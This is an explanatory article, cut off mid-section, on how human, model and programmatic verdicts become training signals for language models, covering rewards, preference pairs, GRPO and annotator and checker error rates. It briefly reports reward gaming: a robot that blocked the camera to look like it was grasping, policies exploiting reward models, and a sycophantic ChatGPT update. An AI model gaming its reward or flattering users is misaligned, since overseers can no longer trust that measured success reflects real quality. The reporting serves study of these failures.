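# How evaluator verdicts on model outputs become training signals

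## What a verdict is and how it can change a model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, until its continuations are plausible. Plausible continuations are often poor answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then fragments about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Making such a model useful takes further training, called post-training, most of which depends on someone or something judging what the model writes.

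A verdict is the judgement that an evaluator, or judge, makes of one output or of several side by side. It affects a model only after developers convert it into a form that a training algorithm can use. They can turn it into a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase, or into a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. They can also use it to choose whether an output goes into the next batch of training data. Each conversion loses different parts of the judgement, and a mistaken verdict does different damage in each.

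### Who judges, and in what form

Paid annotators did most of the judging in early work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that ChatGPT largely adopted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what the customers wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they could get this wrong. Users know what they want, but they usually leave at most a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

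A program can judge an answer when some property of it can be checked mechanically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists algebra software for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, database lookups for facts and the final result for games. Another language model can also judge answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, reports using an earlier DeepSeek model to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness. The model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept only pairs in which the two answers' average scores differed by more than 1. A program or model that gives automatic verdicts during training is called a verifier.

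People are too slow to judge every output of a training run. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that using human feedback directly as a reward is prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The usual remedy is a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited number of verdicts to predict a score for any new output.

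Verdicts also differ in form. The simplest is pass or fail. A rating places one output on a scale. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as invented facts and harmful advice. A comparison ranks outputs without scoring them. The same annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A rubric lists weighted criteria, each judged met or not met, and a program computes a score from those judgments.

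A written critique can hold far more information than any of these, but it contains no number to maximise. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) instead has a model use the critique to write several revisions of its answer. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback, and the model then trains on that text. A graded comparison holds only modest detail, and even that is often discarded before training. Lambert notes that some early projects asked annotators to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer they preferred.

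### Four answers to one question

Suppose the prompt is "If three pencils cost 2 euros, how much do 12 pencils cost?" The model samples four answers. A simple program looks for a numeral in the last line of each and compares it with the stored solution, 8.

| Answer | Working | Last line | Verdict | Sound solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four groups of three, at 2 euros a group | 8 euros | pass | yes |
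| B | Four groups of three, and 12 minus 4 is 8 | 8 euros | pass | no |
| C | Four groups of three, at 2 euros a group | eight euros | fail | yes |
| D | 12 times 3, divided by 2 | 18 euros | fail | no |

The designers want sound solutions, and that quality is the intended reward. The program measures whether a numeral matches, and that measurable stand-in is the proxy reward. Answer B is a false positive: the program accepts an output that should fail. Answer C is a false negative, an output that should pass and does not. Label noise is the general name for verdicts that differ from the ones the evaluator was meant to give, whether they differ at random or in a pattern. (Real checkers are usually better than this one, which gets half its verdicts wrong so that both errors are on show.)

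Human evaluators make the same errors. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This false positive was exploitable, meaning that a policy can learn to trigger it repeatedly. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

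The gap between proxy and intention is subtler for users' verdicts. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer. Answers that people like are usually good, which makes the signal useful, but people also like being agreed with. In an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model was sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes may have combined to cause the problem.

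### How training moves probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the model generates an answer one token at a time, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

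Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to change a policy. Developers supply a prompt and an answer, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make that answer more probable. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the update (Lambert, *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book), so the model learns to respond to prompts but not to write them. The method treats every answer in the dataset as an example to imitate and has no way to mark one as bad.

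Reinforcement learning starts from answers that the policy itself has sampled. Such answers are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy as it currently is. The algorithm then changes the parameters by the policy-gradient rule, which Lambert writes in one line (here with whole answers as the unit):

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the parameters and $\propto$ means "proportional to". The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more probable. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the answer was, which in the simplest case is the reward. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves it out of the update. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with $\Psi$ fixed at 1 and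 the answers taken from a dataset.

Take a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Answers A and B get a push upwards, while C and D contribute nothing and lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. In practice most algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. The four values of $\Psi$ are then 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the update pushes C and D down directly. A baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the expected update unchanged and makes single updates less noisy. (GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, uses as its baseline the average reward of the whole group of answers sampled for the same prompt.)

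### Staying near the starting model

Left alone, this procedure would chase the reward wherever it led. Many training runs therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

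The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ sampled from the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the policy. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, even when moving further would increase the reward.

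The pencil question shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If the four answers are the only possible ones and the starting model gives each a probability of one quarter, the expected reward is 0.5. If training then shifts 98% of the probability to A and B, in equal shares, and leaves 1% each for C and D, the expected reward rises to 0.98 and the KL divergence to about 0.595. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.95. With $\beta$ at 1, it falls to 0.385, so the optimiser would not shift the probabilities that far.

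But the chance of a sound solution is still 50%. At the start it came from A and C, and now nearly all of it comes from A. Training has almost doubled the proxy reward without raising the intended one. Overoptimisation means training past the point where a rising proxy stops raising the intended reward, and in this small case that point comes at the first step. The KL penalty would have slowed the drift without correcting it, because the penalty does not depend on which answers are sound.

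Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to reduce overoptimisation of their reward model. Its strength depends on the scale of the reward as well as on $\beta$. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of openly released models, used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for its smallest model but gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.005 with a reward of 1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. According to Lambert, many later projects that train reasoning on automatic checks have dropped the penalty. The argument for dropping it is that a fixed checker has no learned score for the policy to exploit, though the checker may still have errors, as the pencil question shows.

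### The same verdicts converted three ways

As rewards, the verdicts become 1, 1, 0 and 0. These values cover every sampled answer, so they show that the policy currently passes about half the time, but they omit the reasons for each verdict. A and B receive the same credit, so the false positive counts as a full success. C and D also receive the same reward, although C's only error was in spelling and D got the sum wrong. If training subtracts a baseline from the rewards, C, the false negative, is penalized as much as D.

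To make a preference pair, developers take one passing and one failing answer, which allows four pairs here. A over D teaches the lesson the designers intended, and B over C teaches the reverse. A over C compares two sound solutions and teaches only that numerals beat words, while B over D compares two unsound ones. A pair gives the model one answer to move towards and one to move away from, but it doesn't show whether the chosen answer was any good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Because a pair needs only a comparison, developers can also use pairs where no pass mark exists, as with two short poems about a goldfish. They can then use the pair to fit a reward model, usually with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, or to train the policy directly through a method such as DPO.

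When the verdicts are used as a filter, they leave a dataset of A and B. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning means sampling many outputs, keeping those that pass, and training the model to imitate them with supervised fine-tuning. The dataset includes the full text of both outputs, including B's faulty subtraction, so one of the two examples the model imitates is unsound. It leaves out C and D entirely. The false negative therefore removes a good example but does not push the model away from sound working, whereas in the other two versions it can.

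With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the first policy-gradient step on these four answers is the same, apart from its size, as a step of imitation on the filtered answers, A and B. Later steps differ because reinforcement learning samples new answers from the changed policy and collects new verdicts, while the filtered dataset stays the same.

They also behave differently when every answer gets the same verdict. If all four answers had passed, there would be no pass-fail pair and each reward minus the average would be zero, but the filter would keep all four answers. When the verdicts are scores, the selection rule matters too. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four scored answers each, keeping the best answer per prompt leaves one example for every prompt, while keeping the five best overall takes two answers from the third prompt and none from the fifth. The second rule can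 therefore remove a prompt from the training data because the model answers it badly.

### From video clips to automatic checks

The current methods grew out of work on games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices while the policy trained against it. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took a person less than an hour. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the approach to general instructions. The model was fine-tuned on written demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, using a reward model fitted to rankings. Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.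 In November 2024 *Tulu 3* kept the same objective, replaced the reward model with a checking function, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though others had already done this for mathematics alone. Two months later DeepSeek applied the idea on a far larger scale and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. Its finished model still used nearly every kind of verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* describes answer checks and test suites for reasoning, a reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs judged by another model, a second fitted to 106,000 answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a round of rejection sampling between stages of reinforcement learning.

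## Measuring how reliable the verdicts are

Most preference judgments, such as which of two poems is better, have no answer key, so developers check them indirectly. They ask a second annotator the same question, ask the first annotator again, or include a few items whose answers they already know. These checks detect different faults, so a set of verdicts can pass one and fail another.

### Agreement beyond chance

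The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two early figures. The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons.

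Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The chance level, $p_e$, is the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46. If they instead give pass-or-fail verdicts and each passes 80% of the outputs, chance agreement rises to 68%, so the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

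Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators, to incomplete data and to ordered scales, where a gap of four points counts for more than a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Judgements of open-ended text often fall below 0.667. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how alike two model answers were. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning.

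### From agreement to error rates

Agreement can be turned into an error rate, but only with assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that both annotators err at the same rate $e$, and that their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.16$$

Each annotator errs about 16% of the time. The equation also has a second solution, 0.84, so agreement alone is not enough to rule out that both annotators are usually wrong. For balanced pairs, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, so a kappa of only 0.46 is compatible with annotators who are right five times out of six.

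A third annotator removes the need to assume equal error rates. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 73% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 80%, and 2 and 3 on 70%, the only better-than-chance error rates that fit are about 8%, 22% and 14%, respectively. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) extends this reasoning to many annotators and more than two labels. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and computes how often each annotator disagrees with those answers. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), later models also allow for differences in how hard the items are.

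None of this needs an answer key, but the results depend heavily on the assumption that the annotators' errors are independent. If the two annotators each have an error rate of $e$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$ of the pairs. With a correlation of 0.39, the same 73% agreement implies an error rate of 33%. With a correlation of 0.46, it implies 50%, which is no better than guessing. Two annotators who both favour longer answers could produce this pattern, and their agreement rate would not reveal it. Still, one of them must be wrong on each of the 27% of pairs where they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%.

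The other assumption, that a right answer exists, can be false without changing the agreement rate. Suppose a population splits 84 to 16 on every pair, and everyone is certain of their view. Two people drawn at random would also agree 73% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The 16% are now a minority who have made no mistake, but the calculation would count their verdicts as errors.

### Known answers and repeated questions

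Items with known answers measure accuracy directly. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, admitted only annotators who got at least nine of ten easy comparisons right. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical answers to check whether annotators noticed. Such items catch annotators who click at random or misread the task. They reveal little about accuracy on hard comparisons, because designers choose items that nearly everyone can judge correctly.

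With a larger answer key, developers can measure an evaluator's false-positive and false-negative rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) distinguishes these two rates for automatic verifiers, and also separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. Developers can use the rates to correct an average pass rate. If a judge passes 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones and 62% of all answers, then 60% of the answers are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such rates in its estimates of model quality. But the correction does not identify which verdicts were wrong, and training uses each verdict individually.

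Asking the same person again shows whether a verdict is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, so another annotator could not judge for them. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless responded to it by testing their reward model on strong preferences alone.

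Unstable verdicts also limit any model's measured accuracy. If each person has a settled preference and errs independently in each session, 68% consistency implies an error in one verdict out of five. Even a perfect model of that person's preferences would match only 80% of the verdicts. For the strong preferences, the limit is about 85%. The study's reward model matched 72.8% of those verdicts, and a model judge without special training matched 59.6%.

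Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators rated some pairs a second time, after a long delay and in reverse order, and every second rating fell within one point of the first. Yet agreement between the same annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.329 for meaning. They seem to have applied different standards, each fairly consistently.

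In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for unstable ratings on 100-point scales. One of them, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from many countries. It includes 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person rated both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

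PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar requests. They judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for these requests differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. These gaps are weaker evidence of instability than gaps between ratings of an exact repeat would be, since people may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

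In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistencies did not cancel out, as random errors mostly would. The scale may explain part of this pattern, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may exclude lenient people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

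### How noisy public preference data is

Estimates of label noise vary widely, even for one dataset. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot answers compared on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on it, shuffling the data differently each time, and then used the models to score the training pairs. In about 25% of the pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score. As a check, they had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores agreed most strongly with that label, and on only 16.4% of the 500 where the scores disagreed most strongly.

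*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar test with a single reward model, whose scores contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing the contradicted labels improved later training in both studies, so many of them were probably wrong.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels in conflict with a trained model's predictions:

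| Dataset | Annotators | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | a model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

The flagged labels are only suspected errors, and the two high figures may be partly due to the method. Pan and colleagues model the quality of single answers, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons between answers. A rejected answer can still be good, so a program that flags rejected answers for looking good would mark some correct labels as errors.

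For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators read 50 of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and found more than 40% of them inaccurate. Some of those verdicts may still be right, because an inaccurate answer can be better than the one it was compared with. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested the labels less directly, by reversing some of them and measuring how quickly the reward model's predictions fell back towards 50%. They fell faster on HH-RLHF than on most of the other datasets, which may mean that its labels were already noisy. But HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of similar answers, which would have much the same effect.

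The estimates that rely on reward models can all count sincere minority verdicts as errors, along with careless ones, because a reward model learns the prevailing pattern in its data. The model also reproduces any mistake that most annotators made. If they usually chose the longer answer when it was worse, the model would learn to do so too, and its predictions would contradict the labels of the few who chose correctly.

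### What disagreement means

Calling a disputed label "noise" assumes that someone made a mistake, which is often true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes such as fatigue, fluent wrong answers that persuade people, and standards that drift during a project. The case for a mistake is strongest when facts can settle the dispute, as with the inaccurate answers in HH-RLHF.

The question may also be unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three may answer carefully and would give the same verdicts a week later, but they are judging different qualities.

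Some people have no settled opinion to report, and the evidence for this comes largely from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same when they judge unfamiliar or value-laden answers. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated an identical exchange twice with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as showing a preference constructed on the spot. Because they classified the cases partly by content, the results illustrate their theory more than they test it. For example, they counted conflicting scores for a greeting as no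 preference because a greeting offers little to have a preference about.

Finally, people may hold different values or apply different but legitimate frames. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers one at a time as acceptable or not, with three answers per prompt and three people per answer. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. A method that keeps only one winner per prompt would discard the other acceptable answers.

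That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are more convincing, because they tie some discarded answers to coherent local or cultural views.

Repeating the question and changing the conditions would help to tell these explanations apart:

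| Source of disagreement | Does the same person repeat the verdict? | What should reduce the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Slips change, misconceptions repeat | More time, expertise or fact-checking |
| Unclear question | Yes | A more exact definition of the criterion |
| No settled opinion | Often not, and wording or order sways it | Letting people answer "no preference" |
| Different values | Yes, even after rewording | None of these |

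Averaging over more annotators helps with random slips, but when annotators hold different values, it only makes the majority's view look more certain. Few public datasets can be used to tell these cases apart, because annotators rarely see an item twice. Full testing would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small subset of items would be informative.

### Models as annotators

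A model judge is far more repeatable than a person. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), two runs of the same Llama model reached an alpha of 0.99, and two different models reached 0.80. Agreement between models and crowd workers was notably lower. The researchers took this as possible evidence that the crowd's labels were noisy, but biases shared by the models would produce the same pattern.

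Repeatability doesn't measure accuracy, and noise in the human ratings doesn't always explain why a model judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated model responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. With a correlation that high, random variation among the people is unlikely to be the main reason a model judge's ratings differ from theirs.

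On many tasks, a model agrees with people about as well as another person does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies with models. In the seven where people agreed most, the average agreement among people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people. In the other seven, agreement was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctoral students with six models on 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs and with the models on 74% to 90%. The models agreed with each other on 90% to 96%.

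Model judges can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still rank systems differently. *METC* (2026) describes a system that classifies grammatical errors. On the quality of its labels, model judges agreed with professional annotators 62% to 71% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other about 65% of the time. Yet on English text, both model judges ranked the new system slightly above an older one, while the professionals ranked it slightly below. A small but consistent bias can reverse a close ranking.

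Position can bias a judge, which may favour whichever answer appears first. Developers can detect this by swapping the two answers and asking again. Jin and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. Length bias is harder to isolate because swapping the answers doesn't remove it. People and models both tend to prefer longer answers, and Lambert adds that an answer's opening and formatting can also sway preferences. Testing for length bias requires answers of similar length or a correction for length afterwards. Asking the same judge again doesn't help because it will usually show the same bias. DeepSeek's repeated judging in random order therefore reduces random and positional errors, but not a preference for length.

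### When many judges amount to two votes

Developers often have several models vote, hoping to cancel out individual biases. If judges are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

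The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%, even after an allowance for some items being harder than others. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

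Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The usual remedies did little. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple vote, because it gives more weight to judges who agree with the others, including those who agree on the same mistakes. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

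Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since the reference is only what most people chose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli found similar results on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, against 95.5% for its best member. All nine judges also leaned towards the first answer, despite an instruction not to.

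A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling e-commerce data that was worth about 2.6 votes by the same formula, yet outperformed every one of its members. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different developers.

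## Pass or fail: using a check directly as the reward

When a program can check an answer, developers can skip preference pairs and reward models and use the program's verdict, 1 or 0, as the reward. Wrong verdicts then affect the policy directly, so the damage from checker errors is fairly easy to calculate. Most training of this kind uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek published in 2024, or a close variant.

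### One step of GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break the loop into four steps. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer, or runs it against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The algorithm then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to the rest of its group:

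$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then makes the policy-gradient update with $A_i$ in place of $\Psi$.

Suppose the policy answers the pencil question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker also passes one wrong answer, the three passing answers each get +1.29 and the other five −0.77. This false positive reduces each right answer's advantage by about a quarter. If the checker instead fails one of the two right answers, that answer gets −0.38 and the other right answer gets +2.65.

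When only one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that a group of that size can produce. On a question the policy cannot yet solve, a single false positive therefore gets the strongest possible reinforcement.

As with the four pencil answers, a group with identical rewards provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. With eight answers per group, this happens less than 1% of the time on questions the policy passes half the time, but about 66% of the time on questions it passes 5% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. A checker error can create a false signal in a group that should have identical rewards. If all eight answers are right but the checker fails one, the update makes that right answer less likely, because its advantage is −2.65.

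GRPO can make several updates from the same answers, and it limits them by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Which way checkers err

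Checkers that match a final answer against a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors cites results from Huang and colleagues. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that these checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in a different language, format or notation from the reference. Acceptance rates also vary widely with the checker's configuration. Xin gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same rewritten but equivalent answers, and the share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one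 whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Test suites for code have the opposite weakness, because a wrong program passes unless some test exposes it. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, and fails only when the tree is a long chain. The paper reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used set of coding problems, are wrong. In another set, CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs give correct results but are too slow for the human-written tests. Unlike false-positive rates, these shares of passing programs depend on how many bad programs the model submits.

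Stricter tests can also exaggerate how often the original tests accept wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of programs that an extended suite rejected, but inspection found only about half of those programs to be wrong. Tests written by a model can also reject correct solutions. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests a language model had written were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

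Model verifiers more often accept too much, though some are very strict. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured three reward models after converting their scores to pass or fail. The table also includes two checkers that Cai and colleagues tested, as Gupta and Joshi report.

| Checker | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
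| Answer-matching rules | competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model | competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | programs | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

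For the reward models, the researchers made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct answers or inserting bugs into them. A policy's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot. Error rates can also change as the policy improves. In another study from the review, Zhou and colleagues found that a model verifier without a reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

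### What random errors do to learning

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate, and suppose that errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The gap between them is what the policy can learn from:

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

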